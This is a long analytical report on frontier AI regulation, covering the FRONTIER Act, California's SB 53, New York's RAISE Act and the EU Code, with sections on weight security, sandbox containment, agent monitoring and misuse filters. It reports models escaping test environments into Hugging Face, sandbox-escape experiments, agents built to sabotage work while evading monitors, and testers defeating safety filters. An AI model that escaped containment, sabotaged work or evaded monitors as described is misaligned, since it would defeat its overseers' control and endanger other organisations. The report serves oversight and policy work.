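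An AI model's score on a hard test may be a poor guide to the harm it could cause. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 44 percent of the questions on a test of practical virology, while expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions in their own specialties. That summer, the research group Active Site ran a randomized trial with 153 novices, giving some of them AI models and the rest only the internet. The group with AI was no more likely to complete a series of laboratory tasks modeled on making a virus, with about 5 percent finishing compared with about 7 percent of the other group. The trial used models from mid-2025 and few people finished in either group, so it can't settle what current models would do. It does show that a regulator would be wrong to treat the written test as a measure of how many people could make a weapon.

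Testing can easily miss rare failures that matter a great deal when a model is used at scale. Suppose a developer gives a model 1,000 test tasks and it misbehaves in none of them. At the usual 95 percent level of confidence, the true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a model that handles a million tasks a day would misbehave 3,000 times a day.

### Terms that nobody has defined

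Some gaps come from undefined terms. Under the FRONTIER Act, "loss of control" of a frontier model is a critical safety incident. A developer would have to report one within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, with penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a continuing violation. But the July bill's definitions do not include the phrase. It could arguably cover an agent that visits a website it was told to avoid, one that breaks out of its test environment, or one that copies its own weights to a rented server. A cautious developer might report all three and a less cautious one only the last, and each could defend its reading.

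Defining a "critical safety incident" could take years. Khan cites the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in 2022. Four years later, the government still had not settled which incidents companies must report, although people have been investigating cyberattacks for decades. She expects similar arguments over "critical safety incident", and thinks the definition will affect whether the government hears about real events more than the reporting duty will.

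She finds the same weakness in OpenAI's proposal, which never defines "severe risk" even though its provisions on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability depend on the term. An employee who loses a job after raising a concern would have to prove that the concern was about a severe risk. Without a definition, the employee can't know beforehand whether the law would protect them.

### Four ways to fill the gaps

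Legislators can set a goal and leave the details to **technical standards**, which committees of engineers write. The EU has gone furthest with this approach. In 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The committees missed the April 2025 deadline, and the missing standards were among the Commission's main reasons for proposing in November 2025 to postpone those rules. The standards cover matters like record-keeping and data quality, which engineers understand far better than loss of control.

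Standards also give power to whoever writes them. Khan observes that whoever defines the benchmark for recursive self-improvement "defines what counts as dangerous." OpenAI proposes that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) write the benchmark with the developers, using measurements they supply. Industry has most of the expertise, so excluding it would produce worse standards. Khan proposes publishing the methods, having independent experts validate them and leaving the final wording to the public body.

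She also warns that if Congress displaced state law before anyone had developed the federal methods, companies would face neither. A later starting date for the displacement would avoid this.

A regulator can update rules faster than a legislature can pass new laws. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would review the rules for frameworks at least once a year. Yet changing a binding federal rule generally requires public notice, time for comments and reasons that can survive a lawsuit. Khan defends these steps because the best-informed companies could easily influence an agency that was free to rewrite its rules at will. But the steps take time, and a test can go from useful to saturated while the agency reads the comments. An agency could instead set the goal by formal rule and list the current tests in guidance, which it can change more quickly but cannot enforce in the same way.

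Under **outcome-based duties**, the law states what must not happen and holds the developer responsible if it does. Nobody has to say in advance which safeguards are adequate. This suits harms that are common enough to count, but it is a poor fit for catastrophes, because a careless developer could comply for years through luck, and Khan notes that liability after a catastrophe does not undo the damage.

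Outcome duties would work better for smaller events that come before a disaster, such as stolen weights or a model getting out of its test environment. These have already happened often enough for a regulator to compare how many each developer has had. But such a duty would give developers a reason to look less hard for their own incidents, so it would also require inspections.

A **safety case** shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who has to make a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe in a particular use. A regulator or reviewer then decides whether the argument holds. Britain adopted the method for offshore oil and gas after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Operators there have to show that they have found and controlled the main hazards on their own platforms, because following a checklist isn't enough.

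For a frontier model, the top claim might be that releasing it through a website will not materially help anyone build a biological weapon. The developer could argue that the model lacks the necessary skill, or that its safeguards would stop people from accessing it. The first argument requires testing the model's ability with refusals switched off, and the second requires determined attempts to get past the safeguards. If a test is saturated or the model might have recognized it, the reviewer can see which part of the argument has lost its support.

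OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that the law require safety cases before frontier training. The timing makes sense because testing and internal use carry risks, but the developer can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. The case would have to rest on how smaller models behaved, how well the company can contain and monitor the training run, and a promise to stop if certain signs appear. This kind of forecast would be weakest for a model much larger than any before it, which is when the case matters most.

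A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had missed serious dangers, and that many of those involved had assumed the plane was safe because it had flown for decades. Companies that want to release a model will be at least as tempted to start from the conclusion that it is safe and argue backward. Safety cases need a reviewer with enough skill and authority to reject bad ones.

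### Who decides what the vague words mean

Some people think vague standards are tolerable and may even be best. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the licensed-verifier model, praised the FRONTIER Act for setting one public standard without fixing a single testing method in statute. Competing verifiers would improve their methods, and the government could revoke the license of one whose work proved inadequate. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that writing perfect rules won't work because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law can.

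The law has plenty of experience with open-ended terms. Courts have spent well over a century working out what "reasonable care" means in accidents that no legislator foresaw. American employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards, and inspectors and judges have decided case by case what that duty requires.

But courts refine a vague term by deciding many disputes, and frontier AI may not produce many. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act would also give licensed verifiers immunity from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, so courts would rarely have to decide what counts as a competent assessment. A ruling after a trillion-dollar disaster would come too late to prevent it.

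Critics worry that companies will set their own standards in the meantime. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects that the bill leaves developers to weigh the costs and benefits of releasing a high-risk model, when they have a strong incentive to release it. ARI credits the bill for letting the government halt a release.

The text mostly supports ARI's complaint for developers in the middle tier. Their auditor would check whether they had followed their framework but would not have to judge whether the framework was adequate, so a company with lax thresholds could pass every year. A very large developer would face a verifier who does judge adequacy, which answers part of the complaint. But the verifier's reports would come at least every six months regardless of release dates, so the company could release a model before getting the verifier's opinion.

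Fathom's claim that the bill holds companies accountable to its public standard is also too generous. Under the section on verification, developers face penalties for failures such as not hiring a verifier, denying it access or not responding to its findings, but not for failing the risk-benefit test. A developer could meet the duty to respond by telling its verifier what it intended to do, even if it then did too little. The government could still step in if the risk became imminent, but Fathom itself wants more tools for making companies close gaps before then.

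This problem is likely to get worse. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, because it is harder to understand why they act as they do. If she is right, a vague standard could become harder to apply even as verifiers gain experience.

Vague wording is a reasonable way to keep the law flexible only if someone other than the developer has to decide, in public, what the words mean. Congress could keep the risk-benefit test and direct the Under Secretary to publish how to apply it, including which benefits count, how to treat deaths and how large a disaster to assume. The most important choice would be how to handle uncertainty. In the original example, the developer could have to show that even the highest credible estimate of the risk is below 2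 percent. If credible estimates ran from 1 to 3 percent, the model would fail until the developer added safeguards or produced better evidence, and nobody would have to determine which estimate was correct.

Developers would fairly object that this rule could block nearly every release, because some credible expert can always be found to give a high number. The Under Secretary would have to decide whose estimates are credible and how cautious to be, which is a political judgment as much as a technical one. Under the July bill, developers and the verifiers they hire would make that judgment instead.

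## Published safety frameworks and transparency reports

The American frontier AI laws passed so far mainly require developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. By November 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced one, more than half of them that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). SB 53 now requires one from large developers in California, the RAISE Act will do the same in New York, and the FRONTIER Act would create a national requirement. In the EU, companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act.

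### Writing the framework

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists ten topics that a framework must cover. The developer decides which abilities could make a model dangerous enough to contribute to a catastrophe, such as guiding an untrained person through making a pathogen. It also explains how it will test for those abilities, what safeguards it will apply, and how it will review the test results and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company.

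The remaining topics are the use of outside evaluators, security for unreleased weights, response to incidents, internal governance, industry standards, updates to the framework, and risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

SB 53 only requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, so a company with almost no outside testing could arguably comply by saying so. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same ten topics but requires a description "in detail", which might rule out a one-line answer. The similarity is deliberate. Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that an amendment signed in March 2026 brought New York's law closer to California's, although New York also authorized a new office in its Department of Financial Services to write rules.

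Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act, the July bill from the U.S. House of Representatives, has a list similar to California's, which includes applying safeguards when tests find a danger. The House bill requires developers to review "such mitigation" but has no separate item requiring them to describe it. This looks like a drafting error, which the Under Secretary could fix in the minimum requirements for frameworks.

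The safety and security chapter of the EU Code goes further, naming four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories also have to look for other risks, usually bring in independent evaluators, and say in advance how much risk they will accept and why. They may not go ahead with a model that exceeds that level. The company still chooses the level, but the EU's AI Office can question the choice.

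### A report with each new model

Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. Much of the report covers routine details, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps they took under their framework. A developer can meet these requirements by including the information in a model card.

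This reporting duty has two weaknesses. Each large developer sets out in its own framework how it decides when a modified model needs a new report. The duty also starts at release, so a model used only internally may never have a public report. California instead asks large developers for a confidential summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use every three months.

| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code, safety chapter | FRONTIER Act, section 4 |
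|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Applies from January 2027 | Voluntary code under a binding law | Bill |
| Write a framework | Large developers, since January 2026 | Large developers, from January 2027 | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a covered model | Large developers, one year after enactment or 90 days after qualifying, whichever is later |
| Review it | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly |
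| Explain a major change | Publicly, within 30 days | Publicly, within 30 days | To the AI Office, within five business days | Publicly, within 30 days |
| Report on a new model | Publicly, by release | Publicly, by release | To the AI Office, normally by release | Publicly, by release; later if the release is confidential for security reasons |
| Summarize risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | No separate summary | Every three months, or on a schedule the Under Secretary agrees to |
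| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation per day |

A company at California's $500 million revenue threshold takes in a million dollars in less than 18 hours, and one with $20 billion in annual revenue does so in about 26 minutes. The EU could fine the larger company up to $600 million. A 90-day violation of the FRONTIER Act could cost it $90 million.

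The two state laws fine only large developers. A smaller frontier developer that released a model without a report would break SB 53, but the law's penalty section does not apply to smaller developers. The FRONTIER Act's penalties would cover every frontier developer.

### Companies choose what to promise

Suppose one developer promises not to release a model until outside testers have spent 200 hours trying to get weapons advice out of it, and another promises "appropriate" testing. If both release a model after 100 hours of testing, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, even if the two models are equally dangerous. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises.

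A binding framework is still better than a voluntary one. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights. Publishing a framework also puts pressure on competitors, since a company can't easily call a safeguard impractical when a rival has already committed to it.

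In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the commitments in 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

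The gap between this composite and the median was widest for governance, where the composite scored 75 percent and the median was 20 percent. Companies can copy governance practices from other industries, so many could improve quickly. For risk analysis, the composite reached only 39 percent, probably because the methods are still immature. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored close to zero on looking for unknown dangers. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

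These scores are low partly because the standard requires young companies to give the kind of assurance that nuclear operators give. Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the paper, was also the first author of the work that supplied the benchmark. The study graded documents, so it doesn't show whether a company does more or less than it wrote. It is better evidence of what a court could enforce. Most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as serious as pausing development. The study came out in December 2025, before SB 53 applied, and repeating it would help show whether legal penalties have made the promises more precise or vaguer.

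### The first year of SB 53

The first public dispute came within six weeks. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by not following its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity. In such cases, its framework called for safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and the Midas Project said these did not appear to be in place.

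OpenAI said the Midas Project had misread the framework but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI read the framework as requiring the safeguards only when high cyber risk came with long-range autonomy, and it had said so in the safety report it published with the model. The Midas Project would have had much less evidence without the two published documents. But a company can more easily avoid breaking a promise if it can clarify what the promise meant on the day it releases the model. The group could not take the dispute to court itself, since only the Attorney General can seek penalties.

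California's case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach appears, from news reports, to rely on older law. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on October 1, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on November 16, accusing OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable" environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit alleges public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major lab has identified.

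The Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue over breaches of other statutes, so a breach of SB 53 could still support its case. Under SB 53 alone, the state would have to show that OpenAI had broken its framework, misled the public, or failed to publish or report something. None of these covers the central accusation, that OpenAI tested its models carelessly.

After the breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, whose ten topics cover internal use only in general terms. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the change would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behavior that could breach another organization's security.

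State Sen. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said in February that it was too soon to judge the law (*Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). The state's first yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027.

The EU Code's effects are harder for outsiders to see, because signatories send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office and have to publish summaries only where that would help assess or reduce a systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. The European Commission could not fine anyone under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models until August 2026.

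### When a company weakens its framework

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

SB 53 requires a developer to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, along with a justification, and dropping a pledge to pause is clearly material. But the company doesn't need the state's approval, the new framework can be weaker, and no official judges whether the justification is good. A company could therefore avoid the risk of a fine for breaking such a pledge by removing it first.

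The publication rule still has some value. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had sometimes weakened commitments in earlier revisions without a clear justification, which made it hard for outsiders to tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat. But the 30-day deadline would let a developer relax its framework, release a model and publish the change a few weeks later, and the statute does not specify which version would apply to the release. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring developers to publish changes before they take effect.

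Banning all revisions that weaken a safety framework would be a mistake, because companies would promise less to begin with. There is also a real argument for Anthropic's new condition, since the least careful companies may take the lead if one company stops and its rivals don't. Yet Stelling and colleagues warn that the industry's standards could slip over time if companies measure their own risk against their competitors'. A legal minimum would address both concerns by holding rivals to the same standard. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements could become one if the Under Secretary made them strict enough.

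### Redactions and whistleblowers

California and New York let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would help attackers. But a developer could redact the threshold or test result that readers need to check its claims. Neither state automatically receives the original, so an excessive redaction could go unnoticed unless the state investigated. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, and the EU's AI Office also receives unredacted documents. Giving the government unredacted copies seems clearly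 better than the state approach, as long as the government can keep them secure.

Employees may be the only people who know that a published claim is false. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against "covered" employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the law. Because a company violates the law by breaking its own framework, a safety researcher could report a test that the company promised and then skipped. A vague framework also gives employees less protection, because it makes a broken promise harder to show.

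SB 53 protects employees only if they take their concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. It doesn't protect leaks to the press. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a firing, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. Employees can sue over retaliation, but private parties can't sue over other breaches of SB 53, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

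The main limitation is that the protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on the training team who found a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations.

Illinois has whistleblower protections similar to California's. The RAISE Act has none, so employees in New York would depend on that state's general law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the June draft of the federal legislation would have protected employees who reported violations of federal AI law, but it lacked California's requirements for an anonymous channel and notice to staff. The FRONTIER Act dropped that protection. California's protections would probably survive if the bill passed, because it displaces state rules on what developers must disclose and does not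 mention how they treat whistleblowers.

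## Required security, containment and misuse safeguards

Lawmakers could require every large developer to use specific safeguards, rather than letting each choose its own when it writes its safety framework. The usual proposals are protecting model weights from theft, isolating models during testing, limiting what AI agents can access, monitoring agents as they work, and blocking requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks.

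The EU's AI Act already requires makers of the most capable models to provide "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice lists measures that would meet this requirement.

### Protecting the weights

Weight files are large, so a developer can slow their theft by capping outgoing traffic from the machines that hold them. Copying two terabytes takes about 33 minutes at a gigabyte a second but 23 days at a megabyte a second, which gives a security team time to notice. Anthropic adopted such caps in May 2025 as part of the stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. It reported more than 100 security controls in all, but said it had not designed them to stop the most sophisticated attackers, such as states that single out the company.

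*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND, identifies 38 ways to attack a developer's model weights and defines five levels of security. According to the report, no developer could yet reach the highest level, which would withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. Lawmakers therefore have to decide which attackers the law should require developers to defend against.

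Under the EU Code, each signatory sets a security goal that names the attackers it means to stop, including at least insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. The Code also lists security measures: keeping a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, encrypting the weights with at least 256-bit security, restricting and logging access, and hiring outside security reviewers. The duty ends when a company publishes the weights or securely deletes them, and it doesn't apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download.

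The U.S. House's FRONTIER Act would require large developers only to explain how they secure nonpublic weights against unauthorized modification or transfer. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) describes a now-defunct Senate bill that would have made developers follow cybersecurity standards. Newer bills rely mostly on advice. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act would have the National Security Agency write a playbook on weight theft, insider threats and espionage, according to SC Media's *Bill to require development of federal AI security playbook*. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would create a committee to recommend ways to secure access to models and laboratories.

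Securing a model's files does not prevent distillation, because copying a model this way requires only its answers. Two House members introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act in October to address this. The bill would have NIST work with industry to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, NIST would have 180 days to start talking to companies but no deadline for finishing the standards.

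### Containing a model under test

To find out whether a model can hack, a developer has to let it try. Containment means running these tests on practice machines in a closed environment, or sandbox, with no working route to anyone else's systems.

After OpenAI's models got out of a contained environment and into Hugging Face, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the FRONTIER Act's original sponsors, sought to add "explicit containment prescription guidelines" to the bill. He said at a CSIS event in August that the text assumed developers would do a lot on containment, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). The July version relies on outside assessments, audits and incident reports.

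The bill's clause on securing weights would cover a model that copies itself to another machine, but not one that attacks another company while its weights stay where they are. The rest of a developer's framework deals with catastrophic risk, so the developer could argue that the framework need not address a break-in likely to cost less than $1 billion.

Subramanyam's phrase doesn't specify whether he wants a binding rule or advice, and in August he was still asking for ideas on how to move containment beyond voluntary practice. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy develop "containment protocols" alongside its own testing program, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The EU Code already lists sandboxes, but as a safeguard against a model copying itself elsewhere.

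A containment rule could require test machines to block every outside connection that is not on a short approved list and to hold no working passwords for real systems. An inspector could check both requirements. However, these restrictions would make tests less realistic. A model that normally downloads code from public libraries would have to use copies stored inside the sandbox, and the more artificial the environment, the easier it is for the model to recognize a test.

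The sandbox must also be secure enough to contain the model. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026), written partly by staff of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured whether models could break out of a common type of sandbox. Each sandbox was placed inside a second barrier with no known flaws, to contain any model that escaped. Models could find and exploit known weaknesses in the inner sandbox. The experiment provides little evidence about well-maintained systems, but it supports requiring a second barrier and prompt repair of known flaws.

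### Limiting and watching agents

Agents need access to software and accounts to be useful, but each permission adds to the damage they can do. The standard precaution is to give an agent only the access its task requires. An agent that schedules meetings, for example, needs access to the calendar but not to the payroll system.

The Stop Rogue AI Act would apply this approach to organizations that run agents. Reps. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on September 9, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). NIST would have a year after enactment to write standards for discovering, verifying, monitoring and controlling agents. The standards would call for a continuous, machine-readable inventory of every agent on an organization's systems and tamper-proof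 logs of each agent's actions, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Crowell & Moring note that the standards would also call for layered security, or "defense in depth". If each of three independent safeguards misses one bad action in ten, only one in 1,000 gets past all of them. But real safeguards are rarely independent. For example, an agent that obtains an administrator's password might be able to change its own permissions, delete its logs and switch off the alarm.

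The bill's standards would be voluntary for most organizations, although federal civilian agencies would apply them and contractors bidding for new federal work would face pressure to meet them. Gottheimer therefore overstates its reach when he says, in IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, that it "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country". Some of the bill's backers, including Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, sell network security and could gain customers from it. The bill also leaves out the developer's test environment, so it would do more to help a company in Hugging Face's position notice a strange agent in its network than to stop the agent from escaping that environment.

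Sen. Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act addresses AI agents that act for consumers. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) describes a Federal Trade Commission registry of trusted agents. These agents would have to protect users' data and make clear to websites that they had valid authorization.

Permissions cannot stop an agent from misusing access it legitimately has, so developers also monitor what agents do. The monitor is usually another model that reads the agent's actions and flags suspicious ones. In *Async Control* (2025), AISI researchers simulated coding work inside an AI company. One team built agents that tried to sabotage the work, and another built monitors to catch them. The best monitor missed 6 percent of the sabotage while raising false alarms on 1 percent of honest work.

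Those are good results for a single attack. At 10,000 honest tasks a day, the monitor would still send 100 false alarms to human reviewers, and an agent that attempted sabotage 20 times would have about a 71 percent chance of getting at least one attempt past the monitor, if each attempt had the same odds. Catching the first attempt is often enough, but only if someone can act on the alarm, for example by halting the model. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the technical ability to do this, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*. The EU Code lists monitoring and filtering among the safeguards signatories can use.

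### How well misuse filters hold

Many developers back up a model's trained refusals with filters, separate programs that read the user's messages and the model's answers and block exchanges that seem to help with a weapon or an attack. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic tested its filters on 10,000 machine-written attempts to get forbidden answers. The filters cut the share that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and blocked an additional 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic. On a service handling 10 million conversations a day, that would mean wrongly blocking 38,000 more.

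Machine-written attacks are easier to stop than attacks by determined people. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version in February 2025, four of 339 participants got through all eight levels within about a week.

AISI's findings are more useful because it tests several companies' models and does not sell one. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, said its testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested, though doing so was taking them longer. For biological misuse, they needed about 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. Protection also varied widely between companies and types of request. A novice would probably need much longer than these expert testers, but a single expert can share what works.

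In February 2026, AISI researchers reported that an automated attack could defeat leading filters, including Anthropic's, without guidance from human experts. The attack set off many alarms, which suggests that developers should look for patterns across an account's whole history, because a filter that checks each message alone can miss an attack spread over many messages.

Cyber filters are also hard to calibrate because a security engineer and a criminal may ask the same question about a flaw in a program. A filter strict enough to stop the criminal also hinders the engineer. OpenAI has responded by verifying some security professionals and giving them fewer restrictions, so the safeguard depends partly on who is asking.

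No American frontier statute specifically requires filters, and the leading bills leave the choice to developers. Warner's Secure AI Development Act would make developers give the NSA access for testing before release but would not require them to fix the problems found, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The EU Code requires safeguards that can withstand attempts to defeat them, but sets no minimum number of hours.

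### Warner's ban on bypass tools

Sen. Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would ban some products that defeat AI safeguards, but only safeguards that keep publicly released models from producing child sexual abuse images. The U.S. Senate's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which Warner introduced on July 21 as S. 5057, deals with models that generate realistic images or video. A product that removed a chatbot's refusals about pathogens or malware would fall outside the ban. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) describes the ban much more broadly, as covering software "designed to circumvent AI safety controls".

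The ban applies to anyone who deliberately makes, imports or offers a product designed and promoted to bypass the controls, or who knowingly markets one for that use. Developers whose controls the product bypasses, and people whose likeness appears in the images, could sue for $50,000 without proving how much they had lost. A court could triple the award for a repeat violation within three years.

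The bill also lets people sue if a developer's weak controls allowed someone to misuse their image. But the same subsection prohibits only bypass products, and damages require a violation, so it is unclear what these plaintiffs would have to prove.

Warner's wording resembles the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on tools for breaking copy protection. Security researchers have long complained that the 1998 law discourages legitimate work, and the Librarian of Congress has granted exemptions for some of it. S. 5057 has no exemption for researchers, although those who do not advertise their tools as ways around the controls would probably be safe. If Congress extended the ban to weapons and cyber safeguards, it should add an explicit exemption, because outside testers build tools to get around safeguards in order to find out whether they work.

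### Why released weights are a hard case

Filters and account monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they don't cover copies that users run from published weights. Users can also train away the model's refusals. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start may last longer. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from the nonprofit EleutherAI and AISI removed material related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models then resisted 10,000 steps of additional training on such material, with no noticeable loss of other abilities. They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the conversation. The models were also far smaller than frontier models, and the approach is less promising for cyberattacks, which rely heavily on ordinary programming skill.

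A developer can also test a model on the assumption that users will remove its safeguards. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It reported that even these copies fell short of its o3 model and did not reach the level it treats as high risk. A law could require the same test before any developer publishes the weights of a frontier model, since publication can't be undone.

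The FRONTIER Act would treat publishing a model's weights as a "substantial modification" if it called for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer would then have to issue a new public report, but the bill does not forbid publication. Warner's S. 5057 would let a federal agency keep using an image model that no vendor can fix, as may be the case with an open-weight model, if the agency added its own safeguards and publicly certified that they were sufficient. The China FIREWALL Act would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, but it would not affect anyone else who downloads them.

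AISI's December 2025 report cited estimates that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, a filter on a closed model may delay access to a dangerous ability by less than a year. That delay still helps people who are patching software or preparing vaccines, but the case for expensive filters is weaker if other developers then publish equally capable models without them.

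### Whether a statute should name the measure

Prescriptive rules that name specific measures are clear, and they leave less room for disputes like the one between OpenAI and the Midas Project. Smaller companies may prefer a list of measures to hiring lawyers to interpret "adequate".

Fathom's chief executive opposes "freezing" rules in place, and computer security offers good evidence for his view. For years, organizations made employees change their passwords on a schedule, partly on NIST's advice. NIST reversed itself in 2017 because people responded by choosing weak, predictable passwords, but many companies kept the rule because their auditors or contracts still required it. AI filters could become outdated even faster. In January 2026, about a year after describing its first design, Anthropic reported a new one that added only about 1 percent to computing costs. A law requiring the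 earlier design would have locked in much higher computing costs.

Encryption, access logs and isolated networks have been standard for decades, so a law requiring companies to use them is unlikely to become outdated. Filters and monitors, however, change too quickly for a statute to specify their design.

The EU Code offers a reasonable compromise for security. It lists measures and the objective of each, and signatories can substitute other measures that achieve the same objective. Congress could do the same for weight security and containment, with NIST updating the list. A developer that followed the list would know it had met its duty, and one with a better method could use it after showing an equivalent result. However, a regulator short of security engineers might approve too many of these substitutes. Congress could treat filters differently, by requiring developers to have outsiders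 attack the filters regularly, to publish the general results, and to fix serious failures by a deadline.

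## Government testing before release, and licensing

Developers test most of their own safeguards or hire someone to do it. A government can also have its own testers examine a model before release, and the options differ in how much power those testers have.

Under voluntary access, a developer chooses whether to let officials examine an unreleased model. Under mandatory testing without a veto, the developer must allow the examination but can release the model whatever officials find. Testing with a veto lets the government stop the release. Licensing makes it illegal to train or release a frontier model without the government's permission, and the government can attach conditions to the license or revoke it.

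A veto and a license requirement have similar effects when the government decides on time. If it is late, a developer facing a veto can usually go ahead, while a developer without a license has to wait. This difference may matter more than anything else in the law if the agency has too few staff.

### The June 2026 executive order

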